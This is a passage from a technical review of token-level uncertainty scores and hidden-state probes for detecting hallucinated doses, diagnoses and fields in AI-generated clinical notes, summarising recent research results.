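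Certainty also varies with the type of token. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) sorts the tokens of models' reasoning into word-like text, formatting, mathematical symbols and digits. Digits, symbols and formatting all had higher average certainty than words, for every model and measure tested. If the same holds in clinical notes, one threshold for all tokens would flag too many ordinary words and too few doses. A team could instead compare each token's certainty with that of other tokens of the same type.

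### Equal entropy with and without doubt about a fact

Suppose a discharge note is about to give a patient's metoprolol dose, and the model assigns probabilities of 0.5 to 25 mg, 0.3 to 50 mg and 0.2 to 100 mg. The entropy is

$$-(0.5\log 0.5 + 0.3\log 0.3 + 0.2\log 0.2) = 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32 = 1.03 \text{ nats}.$$

A few lines later, the note names the condition that the drug treats. The model gives "hypertension" a probability of 0.5, "high blood pressure" 0.3 and the abbreviation "HTN" 0.2. The entropy is again 1.03 nats, and any other score that depends only on the probabilities is also the same, including the surprisal of the most likely choice and the margin. But the three terms here mean the same thing, so the model's prediction is uncertain about a fact only in the dose example. A reader who checked both flags would find only the dose flag useful.

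Any repair has to add information about what the candidates mean. The table shows the values that four repairs would ideally produce for these two examples, assuming the note contains the most likely candidate.

| Score | Three doses | Three names for hypertension |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary entropy | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| Semantic entropy | 1.03 | 0 |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.5 | 1 |
| Probability summed over a cluster of like tokens | 0.5 | 1 |
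| Entropy adjusted for contradiction | 1.03 | near 0 |

Semantic entropy, which dates from 2023, is the entropy of the distribution over meanings. After a program has sampled $N$ answers, a second model puts two of them in the same group if each implies the other. The score over the groups $C_k$ is

$$\mathrm{SE} = -\sum_k \hat p(C_k)\log \hat p(C_k).$$

The share of samples in group $C_k$ can serve as $\hat p(C_k)$, or the program can calculate $\hat p(C_k)$ from the probabilities of the sampled answers. If ten answers split five, three and two among the doses, the semantic entropy is 1.03. If they split the same way among the names for hypertension, they all form one group and the semantic entropy is zero.

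In the tests by Seifi and colleagues, semantic entropy with ten sampled answers took about eleven times as much computation as producing a single answer. On short answers it did not improve on token entropy, with an AUROC of 0.73 against 0.75 for token entropy at a temperature of 1. Models often gave the same short answer every time, and multiple-choice answers fell into only 1.4 to 2.3 groups on average, so many scores were at or near zero. Semantic entropy had a clear advantage only on long answers, where the AUROC of token entropy dropped to 0.57. To use it on a finished note, a program would have to turn each statement into a question, such as "What dose of metoprolol does the patient take?", and then sample answers from the record.

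Claim-conditioned probability, which Fadeeva and colleagues introduced in 2024, brings meaning down to the level of the token. At each position, a program substitutes the likeliest alternatives for the token in the text. A natural language inference model, which classifies whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither, then compares each altered version with the original. The score is

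$$\mathrm{CCP}_t = \frac{\text{probability of tokens that keep the meaning}}{\text{probability of tokens that keep or contradict it}}.$$

If the note has 25 mg, the other two doses contradict it and the score is 0.5/1.0, or 0.5. If the note has "hypertension", all three names keep the meaning and the score is 1. The fraction leaves out alternatives that neither keep nor contradict the meaning, so uncertainty about what to mention next does not lower the score either. After "we transitioned you to oral", for example, a model might give "oxycodone" a probability of 0.3 and a rival drug 0.1, and spread the other 0.6 over words that would begin a different sort of statement. The claim-conditioned probability of "oxycodone" is then 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1), or 0.75.

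The inference model makes this slow, and two methods from 2026 try to avoid using it. In *Semantic Token Clustering for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models*, Cao, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) sort the model's whole vocabulary into clusters in advance, using token embeddings, the vectors that represent each token before any context is added. When the model writes "TV", the program adds up the probabilities of all tokens in the same cluster, including "television". It also adds the probability of any token that matches the beginning of the text that follows, so "tele" counts towards "television". The uncertainty of an answer is one minus the product of these sums.

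On three sets of general-knowledge questions and six open models, clustering raised the AUROC by 0.011 to 0.057 over the plain probability of the answer. With Qwen2.5-7B, for example, it rose from 0.770 to 0.827 on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, but only from 0.891 to 0.902 on TriviaQA. Clustering added 98% less computing time on average than claim-conditioned probability did.

The clusters don't depend on context, so a token with several meanings may land in the wrong one, as Cao and colleagues acknowledge. In clinical text, a worse failure would be grouping "25" with "50", or "left" with "right", which could happen because such tokens occur in very similar contexts. The program would then add together the probabilities of competing doses and report no uncertainty. The method would also probably miss that "hypertension" and "high blood pressure" mean the same thing, because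 the second phrase begins with the token "high", which is unlikely to share a cluster with "hypertension".

*Kernel Token Contradiction* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2026) looks for candidate tokens that exclude each other. In one example, a model that has written "$1," divides its probability between "699" and "499", which give contradictory prices. After the price, it divides its probability between "an" and "the", which differ only in phrasing. To tell these cases apart, the method finds the tokens that most often appear directly before or after each candidate on Wikipedia. Two prices can replace each other in a sentence, so they have similar neighbours, whereas "an" and "the" do not. The more neighbours two candidates share, the more contradictory the method rates them.

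The program then builds a graph in which compatible candidates have strong links and contradictory ones have weak links or none. With $A$ for the table of link strengths and $D$ for the diagonal matrix of their row sums, it computes

$$L = D - A,\qquad \kappa = e^{-\tau L},\qquad M = \frac{\Pi^{1/2}\kappa\,\Pi^{1/2}}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Pi^{1/2}\kappa\,\Pi^{1/2})},$$

where $\Pi$ holds the candidates' probabilities on its diagonal and $\tau$ sets how strongly linked candidates merge. The score is the entropy of the eigenvalues of $M$. If the three doses have no links, $L$ is zero and $\kappa$ changes nothing. The eigenvalues are then 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the score is the ordinary entropy of 1.03. If all candidates are fully compatible, one eigenvalue of $\kappa$ stays at 1 and the others shrink. With ten candidates and $\tau = 0.3$, they shrink to about 0.05, so that the candidates count as nearly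 one and the score approaches zero.

Dentan and colleagues tested their method on 9,359 claims from 698 hand-annotated texts in four languages. Claim-conditioned probability had the better AUROC overall. But among the claims that each method rated most suspect, up to the point where it had found 20% of the errors, their method had an average precision of 78%, against 69% for claim-conditioned probability. Their method added 5.6% to generation time and needed no GPU. Versions of claim-conditioned probability with a comparable AUROC added 46% with a GPU and up to 369% without one.

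Much of this performance comes from ordinary entropy. Removing the information about contradiction while keeping the same candidates lowered the AUPRC only from 0.476 to 0.452, whereas removing the probabilities instead lowered it to 0.404. The method could also fail on the example that motivates it, because "HTN" and "hypertension" can replace each other in a sentence just as two doses can. Dentan and colleagues found that the method rated 100 pairs of synonyms as substantially more compatible than other related words, but medical abbreviations would need a separate check, preferably with neighbour counts from clinical notes.

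These repairs all separate doubt about facts from doubt about wording, but they do not distinguish a lack of support in the record from a lack of knowledge in the model. A model trained on thousands of records of patients taking 25 mg of metoprolol may give that dose a high probability even when the record at hand lists no dose. Dentan and colleagues explicitly exclude errors that conflict with a supplied text.

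### Exam questions and open cases

Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem of wording because each answer is a single letter and no two letters mean the same thing. Choosing one letter also excludes the rest, as in the example with three doses. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025) gave nine models 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing examination. Each model had to give the letter of its answer and then its confidence from 0 to 100, with no reasoning or comment. The researchers compared this stated confidence with the probability of the letter.

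| Model | Accuracy or size | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, letter probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89% correct | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 billion parameters | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4 | Not disclosed | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion parameters | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 56.5% correct | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| GPT-3.5 | Not disclosed | 0.52 | 0.70 |

For all nine models, the probability of the answer letter predicted correctness better than the model's stated confidence did. Stated confidence hardly varied and was typically between 90 and 100, whether or not the answer was right. At the probability threshold that best separated right from wrong answers, GPT-4o was correct on 98% of the questions above it and 66% of those below. The larger Llama model was correct on 96% and 59%, respectively.

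The useful differences in probability lay in a very narrow range. For four of the nine models, including GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the best threshold rounded to 100%, so an answer with a probability of 98% would count as doubtful. All nine models were overconfident to some degree, so a clinician who read the probability as the chance of being right would be misled.

The score was also worse at separating right from wrong answers in the less accurate models, where it would be most useful. It was close to chance when small models answered questions from mainland China's licensing examination (an AUROC of 0.56 for Phi-3-Mini and 0.59 for the smaller Llama). Bentegeac and colleagues suggest that these models had seen little Chinese text in training. The score may have the same problem in a hospital that runs a small model on its own computers, on notes in a language other than English.

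The entropy over the possible answers performed about as well as the letter's probability, with an AUROC of 0.82 for GPT-4 and 0.87 for GPT-4o on both measures. Perplexity, which combines the probabilities of all the tokens in the response, did worse, for example 0.77 against 0.84 for the larger Llama model. The response had a fixed template, so most of its tokens had little to do with whether the answer was right, and the share of such tokens is even larger in a clinical note.

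Token probabilities lose much of their lead when the answer is free text. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Llama 3 answered about 700 open-ended questions about diagnosis and treatment after reasoning step by step, and physicians graded the answers. Agreement among 15 sampled answers was usually the best predictor of correctness, and the best version of this measure had an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.79 on diagnosis, depending on the model. The average and lowest token probabilities often had AUROCs below 0.70, and they did worse with GPT-4 and Llama 3 than with the two older models. However, token probabilities were the best predictor for Llama 2 on treatment questions.

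The two sets of results are compatible because the tasks differ. In the exam, the answer is a single token that the model writes immediately. In the open cases, the model reasons first, and its answer has many tokens and possible wordings. Sampling removes the effect of wording by comparing complete answers, and it also captures cases where different lines of reasoning lead to different diagnoses. But the models are all older, and both experiments test medical knowledge, so neither shows how well the scores detect a statement that a patient's record does not support.

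### Fields extracted from notes

Many hospitals want language models to fill in a table from a note, for example with the stage of a tumour or whether the patient smokes. A fixed format brings this task closer to the multiple-choice case, and the calculation is simple when only two labels are permitted. *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning* uses GPT-4o and Llama 3 to predict, for instance, whether a patient with sepsis "survives" or "dies". It adds up the log probabilities of the tokens in the label, takes the exponential to get the label's probability, and assigns the remainder to the other outcome. The last step assumes that all the remaining probability belongs to the other label, but some of it may belong to a capitalised version of the same label or to an unrelated opening word.

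A field with more possible values requires a search for the likely ones. *CeRTS* (Certainty Retrieval Token Search; Schimmelpfennig, Bhattarai and colleagues, 2025) takes all the likely sequences into account, whereas previous methods used only the probabilities of the sequence that the model wrote. The method relies on JSON, a text format in which each field has a name and a value between fixed punctuation marks. These marks show where a value starts and ends, so a program can follow the likely alternatives to the end and compare complete values. In free prose, an alternative token might lead into a completely different sentence.

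In an invented example, a model has to fill in the stage of a lung tumour, and the program follows each likely sequence of tokens from the opening quotation mark to the closing one.

| Tokens in the value | Probability | Value |
|---|---|---|
| "III", "A" | 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 | IIIA |
| "III", "B" | 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 | IIIB |
| "Stage", "IIIA" | 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 | IIIA |
| "Stage", "IIIB" | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 | IIIB |
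| "II" | 0.10 | II |

If the program treats "IIIA" and "Stage IIIA" as the same value, their combined probability is 0.66. The most likely single path has a probability of only 0.42, which on its own would suggest serious doubt. The main alternative, IIIB, has 0.24. The reviewer can then see how likely the entry is and which alternative to look for in the record. The search takes little compute because most paths have a negligible probability and it can abandon them early.

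Schimmelpfennig and colleagues tested the method with eight open models on clinical features from the discharge summaries of lung cancer patients. It separated correct from incorrect values better than the leading earlier estimator for every model, and its Brier score was better for most of them. Confidence matched accuracy most closely for Qwen-2.5.

The method had trouble with DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out a chain of reasoning before it answers, and Schimmelpfennig and colleagues attribute this to the reasoning steps. A likely mechanism is that the reasoning text settles the value before the model reaches the field. If the reasoning ends with "so the stage is IIIA", the model only has to copy the value, and it will give "IIIA" a probability close to 1 however uncertain the earlier steps were. The search would then find no alternative values.

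Averaging over the whole chain of reasoning does not solve this. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Probability Is Not Enough*, tested eight open models on competition mathematics and found that average token probability had a mean calibration error of 42.4%. They then counted the tokens at which a second model's next-token distribution differed strongly from the first model's. Confidence based only on that count had an error of 13.0%. Mathematical reasoning differs greatly from reading a hospital record, but the result suggests that disagreement at a few tokens is a better guide to the reliability of a long text than its average token probability. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) also notes that researchers developed most logit-based methods for short outputs.

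A field also needs a value for missing information. If the format requires a tumour stage but the record does not give one, the model must still distribute its probability over the permitted stages, and it may put nearly all of it on the most common one. Adding "not stated" as a permitted value lets the model assign probability to that instead.

Some systems combine the probabilities with other evidence. *Beyond Logprobs* (2026), on extracting fields from scanned documents, adds features that record whether the extracted value matches any text on the page. A value that matches nothing is suspect, however confident the model was. In *Uncertainty-Aware Structured Data Extraction from Full CMR Reports via Distilled LLMs*, Yu, Martin and colleagues (2026) turn reports of heart scans into structured data. They base each field's confidence on whether the value is plausible given the usual distribution,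 whether it stays the same when the model runs again, and whether it fits the other fields. The last check suits cardiology because the share of blood that the heart pumps out with each beat should match the volumes elsewhere in the report. Their system gets 99.65% of the variables right, so the confidence score has to pick out the few errors among thousands of correct values.

### Access to the probabilities

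Open models make the full distribution and the logits available at every position, but commercial providers choose what to return. In May 2024, Bentegeac and colleagues had to leave out Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini because neither returned log probabilities, while OpenAI returned them for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The more recent *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains* obtained log probabilities from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and from Llama 4 Maverick, an open model.

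Those results do not automatically apply to the models on sale at the end of 2026. A provider can change what it returns with each release, or return probabilities for one model and withhold them for another. A hospital should therefore check three things for the exact model and settings it plans to use. The first is how many alternatives the provider returns at each position, since a short list makes the entropy too low. The second is whether the provider returns probabilities for text that the user supplies, which are needed to score an existing note, or only for text that the model generates. The third, for a reasoning model, is whether the probabilities cover the reasoning or only the final answer, since most of the uncertainty may have disappeared by then.

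Without any probabilities, a program can still estimate uncertainty by sampling several answers and checking how well they agree, or by asking the model how confident it is. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) tested both methods on three reasoning models and 17 tasks in mathematics, science and the humanities. Stated confidence was the better signal when they took only a few samples, although it had performed poorly with older models in the medical exam. Combining the two methods helped most, raising the AUROC by up to 12 points on average with just two samples.

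The length of a model's reasoning is another uncertainty signal that can be measured without output probabilities. *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* (2025) finds that training a model to reason makes both the length of its reasoning and its stated confidence more informative about whether its answer is right. *Different Questions, Different Models* (2025) uses a similar score for clinical questions, based on how reasoning models behave as they work through them. It also finds that the reliability of uncertainty scores depends on the medical specialty and question type.

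These substitutes rate whole answers. To find the wrong word in a finished note, a hospital can run a separate open model over the record and the note with teacher forcing. Li and colleagues did something similar for DeepSeek-V3.2, which they treated as a closed model. They ran two other models over its reasoning and counted the tokens where the two disagreed. This lowered the calibration error of DeepSeek's stated confidence from 32.1–40.2% to 13.7–16.3%.

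When an open model scores text it did not write, the probabilities describe its own predictions and do not measure how sure the original writer was. This matters less when checking whether the patient's record supports a statement, because any capable model that has the record can help to judge whether it makes a word likely. However, a weaker model will give low probabilities to correct statements that it fails to connect with the record, such as a diagnosis that follows from a set of laboratory values. The hospital also has to run the model itself, which requires hardware but keeps the record on its own computers.

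## Training a probe on the model's hidden states

When an open model processes a note, it produces a hidden state at every token as well as a next-token distribution. A probe is a small classifier that uses the hidden state to predict a property of the token, such as whether it belongs to a false or unsupported statement. Unlike using output probabilities, training a probe requires texts in which someone has already marked the errors. But a probe can use information the model has computed even if it has little effect on the next word. Obeso and colleagues built such probes for long answers, and most of the steps would be the same for a clinical note.

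### From a hidden state to a score

The first step is to choose a layer. Obeso and colleagues take the hidden state 95% of the way through the model, which means after layer 30 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and after layer 76 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B. At each token $i$, they compute

$$p_i = \sigma(w^\top h_i + b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

where $h_i$ is the hidden state and training sets the values of $w$ and $b$. The product $w^\top h_i$ measures how far the hidden state lies in one particular direction, and the logistic function $\sigma$ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. A total of 0 gives a score of 0.5, for example, and a total of 3 gives 0.95. For Llama-3.1-8B, the whole probe consists of 4,096 weights and one constant, which stay the same at every position.

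The hidden state at "oxycodone" depends on both the drug name and the text before it, so a probe can respond to a suspicious combination of the two even if the model gave the name a high probability.

Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ to reduce the cross-entropy, which adds a penalty of $-\log p_i$ for each token in a hallucinated entity and $-\log(1-p_i)$ for every other token. An entity counts as hallucinated if a model with web search found it false or could not confirm it. Most tokens belong to no entity. In an answer of 500 tokens with 50 inside entities, 90% of the penalties would come from ordinary words, and the probe could do well by giving every token a low score. Obeso and colleagues therefore multiply the penalty by ten for tokens inside any marked entity, which raises the entities' share of the total weight to 53% in this example. Correct entities get the extra weight too, so the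 probe has to distinguish real dates from invented ones, not just dates from ordinary words.

### When only part of a span is wrong

In a marked span such as "born in 2002", only the final "02" may be wrong. Suppose the probe gives the tokens "born", "in", "20" and "02" scores of 0.05, 0.05, 0.2 and 0.9. These scores are nearly ideal, but if all four tokens are labeled as errors, the total cross-entropy is about 7.7, almost all of it from the three correct tokens. Training would push their scores up, and the probe would start to flag "born in" before correct dates as well.

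The span-max loss avoids this by using only the highest score in each span. In the example, the penalty is $-\log 0.9$, or 0.11. If the date were correct, the same scores would give a penalty of $-\log(1-0.9)$, or 2.30, which can fall only if the highest score falls. One high score is therefore enough in a wrong span, but every token in a correct span has to score low. The full loss combines both kinds of penalty:

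$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{probe}} = (1-\omega)\sum_i \alpha_i\,\mathrm{CE}(y_i, p_i) \;+\; \omega \sum_s \mathrm{CE}\big(y_s, \max_{i\in s} p_i\big).$$

Here CE is the cross-entropy, $\alpha_i$ is the weight of 10 or 1, and $y_i$ and $y_s$ are the labels of token $i$ and span $s$. During training, $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1, so the loss moves from using every token, which keeps early training stable, to concentrating on the most informative token in each span.

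As $\omega$ approaches 1, the first sum disappears, and so does the penalty for high scores on words outside the marked spans. If the probe then wrongly flags such words, the tests would not detect it, because Obeso and colleagues score only marked entities, using the highest token score in each. A finished clinical note has no such marks, so a hospital would also need a way to find the entities. *Features as Rewards* (2026) uses two probes for this. One predicts whether a token belongs to the same entity as the token before it, and the other classifies each complete entity as hallucinated or not.

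### Adapting the model as well

A linear probe's performance depends on how well a single direction in the hidden state separates errors from correct text. Obeso and colleagues also train a version that changes the hidden states, using low-rank adapters (LoRA). LoRA keeps a weight matrix $W$ fixed and adds the product of two much thinner matrices to it. A full update to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million trainable parameters, while an update of rank 16 has 131,072. They place adapters in every layer before the probe and train them together with it.

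The same layers also produce the model's text, so the adapters can make the model write differently. To limit this, Obeso and colleagues add a second term to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{probe}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}.$$

For $\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}$ they try the ordinary language-modelling loss and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the adapted model's next-token distribution is from the original's. The table shows the effect on Llama-3.1-8B. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4.1 preferred the adapted model's answer to the original's, so 50% means no change.

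| Version | KL divergence | Win rate | MMLU accuracy | AUROC on long answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, model unchanged | 0 | 50.0% | 70.9% | 0.854 |
| LoRA, no penalty | 0.105 | 35.9% | 63.4% | 0.894 |
| LoRA, language-modelling penalty, λ = 0.01 | 0.050 | 34.4% | 67.4% | 0.894 |
| LoRA, KL penalty, λ = 0.5 | 0.005 | 52.8% | 71.2% | 0.890 |

Training with the KL penalty keeps about nine-tenths of the gain in detection and barely changes the model's behaviour. But most of the main results come from the third version, which writes noticeably worse answers than the original model. In some hand-picked examples, adapters trained with little penalty also made the model more cautious. In one, the models were asked how to treat mania in a woman who had just given birth. The original Llama-3.3-70B gave a lithium dose that Obeso and colleagues consider too low, while the adapted model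 gave no dose.

The penalty is necessary when one model writes and scores at the same time, for example so that it can stop writing when a score gets too high. A hospital that only checks finished notes doesn't need the penalty, because it can keep a separate adapted copy of the model for scoring.

### Results on long and short answers

Obeso and colleagues trained the probes for their two main Llama models on about 25,000 answers from five models. About 22,000 of these were long answers, which cost roughly $0.70 each to annotate, or about $15,000 in total. Training the LoRA probe for the smaller model took less than two hours on one GPU, so annotation is the main expense.

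The table gives the AUROC for entropy, semantic entropy and both probes. LongFact consists of long factual answers of the kind used in training. HealthBench has medical questions from laypeople and health professionals, and MATH has competition problems. Neither probe trained on prompts from HealthBench or MATH, although their training set included other medical questions.

| Test set and Llama model | Entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
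|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, 8B | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| LongFact, 70B | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| HealthBench, 8B | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| HealthBench, 70B | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| TriviaQA, 8B | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| TriviaQA, 70B | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| MATH, 8B | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| MATH, 70B | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

Probes have their largest advantage on the medical questions. At a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of supported entities, the 70B model's LoRA probe finds 71% of the hallucinated ones, compared with 65% for the linear probe and 24% for entropy. If 100 of 1,000 entities were hallucinated, the LoRA probe would catch 71 and raise 90 false alarms, so more than half of its flags would be wrong. Obeso and colleagues consider this too unreliable for high-stakes use.

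On short trivia answers, the simple scores do nearly as well as the probes, and with the 8B model entropy does better than the linear probe. But this test is easier than ordinary use, because Obeso and colleagues sampled five answers to each question and kept only the questions that the model got right every time or wrong every time. Entropy's AUROC also falls from 0.94 with the 8B model to 0.84 with the larger one, while the linear probe improves. One possible reason, suggested in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026), is that as models learn to admit when they are unsure, the errors that remain are mostly confident ones, which output uncertainty is least able to detect.

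Asking a model whether it has hallucinated is a poor substitute for a probe on long text. Obeso and colleagues asked models whether a given sentence from their own answers contained a hallucination. The replies had an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.89 on trivia but only 0.58 to 0.68 on long answers. Fine-tuning the models for this task barely helped.

### Moving a probe to other texts and models

Short answers take much less work to label than long ones, but probes trained only on short answers can perform worse on long ones. Obeso and colleagues trained linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B and found that, on long answers, trivia-trained probes stayed about 0.10 AUROC behind probes trained on long answers, regardless of the number of training examples. On trivia, probes trained only on long answers came within 0.05 AUROC of trivia-trained probes. A team that wants to check clinical notes should therefore label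 at least some complete notes, not only single extracted facts.

Probes transfer well from one model's text to another's, so a hospital could use an open model to check notes from a commercial model whose hidden states it cannot access. Across five models, a LoRA probe's AUROC on text from a different model was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of its AUROC on text from its own. Larger models made better detectors. Every detector did worse on text from larger models, perhaps because a small model lacks the knowledge to recognise some of a larger model's correct statements. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (Mrykhin and Malykh, 2026) also found that larger models made better detectors, using trivia answers from Qwen and Gemma models.

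A change of task reduces a probe's performance far more. Mrykhin and Malykh trained linear probes on two of three question sets and tested them on the third. The AUROC was close to chance, at 0.55 on trivia, 0.57 on school mathematics and 0.51 on medical exam questions. Those probes judged whole answers from a single position, and the three sets differ greatly in format, so the result is compatible with the success on HealthBench. But it suggests that the success depends on HealthBench sharing the training data's format, kind of label and some of its subject matter.

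### The first token of an error

The signal is strongest at the first token of a hallucinated span. In *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, Snel and Oh (2025) studied RAGTruth, nearly 18,000 responses in which people marked the words that the source text does not support. For four open models, entropy distinguished the first token of an unsupported span from supported tokens with an AUROC of nearly 0.8, but the AUROC for later tokens was only slightly above 0.5. Once a model has written "oxy", it completes "oxycodone" almost automatically, whether or not the patient received the drug. The typical span was six to eight tokens long, so averaging over a span combines one useful value with several that carry almost no information.

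In "born in 2002", by contrast, the last token is the informative one, because the marked span begins with two correct words. Taking the highest score in the span works in both cases. A program that does not know the span's boundaries could flag the text from the suspicious token to the end of the word or phrase.

Snel and Oh tested only output scores, and even the first token of a hallucinated span was much easier to detect in some responses than in others. They suggest that hidden states may make the difference between first and later tokens clearer. *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) trains a probe with one label for the first token of a hallucinated span and another for the rest.

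### Scores that need no marked errors

A semantic entropy probe learns from the model's own uncertainty, so it needs no annotators. To train one, a program samples several answers to each question, calculates their semantic entropy and labels it high or low according to a threshold (*ShED-HD*, 2025). A linear classifier then learns to predict that label from the hidden state of a single answer. After training, the program no longer has to sample several answers. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024), the paper that introduced the method, found that these probes transferred better to new tasks than probes trained on correctness, but did not match methods that used ten times as much computation.

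A hospital could train such a probe on its own documents, but the probe would share semantic entropy's weakness. If a model gives the same wrong dose in every sample, the training label is "low uncertainty", and the probe learns to treat similar cases as safe. The probe, like semantic entropy, also scores only whole answers.

Attention provides another signal that requires no labels. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) introduces RAUQ, which is based on the observation that a few attention heads normally give the preceding token a high weight and that this weight drops during a hallucination. In each layer, the program selects the head with the highest average attention to the preceding token. It then calculates a confidence for each token in turn:

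$$c_t = \alpha\,p_t + (1-\alpha)\,a_t\,c_{t-1},$$

where $p_t$ is the token's probability, $a_t$ is the selected head's attention to the token before it, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) lists the remaining steps: take the negative average of $\log c_t$ over the answer for each layer, and use the largest of these values as the answer's uncertainty.

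The intermediate values $c_t$ could also serve as token scores, and low confidence in the first piece of a word lowers the confidence of the pieces that follow. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.5, the attention is 0.8 and the preceding word has a confidence of 0.9. If the first piece of a drug name has a probability of 0.2, its confidence is 0.46. If the second piece has a probability of 0.99, its confidence is only 0.68, compared with 0.86 after a confident first piece.

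Attention may also show whether the model is using the record. *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (2025) cites evidence that models contradict a supplied text when they attend to their own earlier output instead of the text. RAUQ does not measure this directly, because the only attention weights it uses are those on the preceding token.

### Layers and more complex probes

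The best layer varies with the model and task. Mrykhin and Malykh found that the median best layer was 25 of 36 in Qwen3-8B and 57 of 64 in Qwen3-32B, so a fixed rule such as 95% of the model's depth can miss it. Testing several layers on held-out notes takes little extra compute, because one pass through the model produces the hidden states for all of them. If the probe scores a whole answer, the choice of token also matters. According to *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (2026), the last token is often a noisy choice, and earlier work did much better by probing the exact words that give the answer. Finding those words usually requires knowing the correct answer, but a token probe avoids this problem by scoring every position.

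It is less clear whether a more complex classifier helps. Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, used a small neural network on the annotations from Obeso and colleagues, with Qwen2.5-7B as the model. They report an AUROC of 0.953 on LongFact, against 0.902 for a linear probe. However, their accuracy column has the same figures to four decimal places, and accuracy is a different measure, so at least one column is probably wrong. The neural network raised recall at a 10% false-positive rate only from 0.69 to 0.70. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) compared the two kinds of classifier on 12 combinations of model and dataset, and their AUROCs never differed by more than 0.01.

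Changing the model's input may help more. Mrykhin and Malykh insert a few trainable vectors into the input, usually before the text, without changing the model's weights. On medical exam questions, this raised the AUROC from 0.74 to 0.84 with Qwen3-32B and from 0.70 to 0.73 with Qwen3-8B. With the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters), both methods performed close to chance.

### What the probe measures

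A probe with a high AUROC may have learned to detect the model's uncertainty, the truth of the statement, or features of text that tends to contain errors, such as obscure names and precise dates. AUROC alone cannot distinguish between these. The difference matters in a hospital, where a dangerous error may involve a common drug at a common dose, and a probe that relies on such features could miss it.

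If hidden states recorded truth, a probe should also catch errors that the model makes confidently. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 12,293 factual sentences for a model to complete, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". A model may answer "Chicago" because it has often seen the two names together. To identify such errors, the researchers blocked attention from the end of the sentence to the person's name. They classified an error as driven by an association if this changed the next-token distribution by more than the average for correct answers. The table shows how well several signals separated each kind of error from correct answers in Llama-3-8B.

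| Signal | AUROC, errors driven by association | AUROC, other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Hidden state at the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the subject's name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the subject on Wikipedia | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly show whether the model is recalling something it learned, not whether it is true. The last row supports this, since the number of people who read about a subject can be used to detect the easier errors almost as well as the hidden state can. Their sorting method partly guarantees the result for attention, and they tested only short factual completions. Still, the same could happen in clinical text, since a model may recall a common dose such as metoprolol 25 mg in the same way whether or not the patient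 takes it.

Other experiments compare probes with predictions based on the visible text. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) finds that hidden states predict correctness at most about three percentage points better than features of the question, including its category. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) found in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* that ten features of the visible answer matched or beat hidden-state probes when models generated text in the usual way. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) cites an early truth probe whose accuracy fell to chance when researchers added negation to the test sentences.

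Obeso and colleagues compare their probes with measures of uncertainty and with the model's own judgement, so their main results cannot rule out that the probes rely on surface features. Their strongest evidence that the probes detect something deeper is the result on mathematics, where there are no invented names or dates to recognise. But they score each solution by its highest-scoring token, and longer solutions have more chances to contain a high score. Longer solutions are also wrong more often, as *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) points out, so length alone could produce part of the AUROC on mathematics.

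The same paper also provides evidence that probes detect more than question difficulty. Hidden states add little to a baseline that includes difficulty when comparing answers to different questions, but they still help separate right from wrong answers to the same question, where difficulty is equal. A clinical test could use this design by scoring two copies of a note that differ only in one dose.

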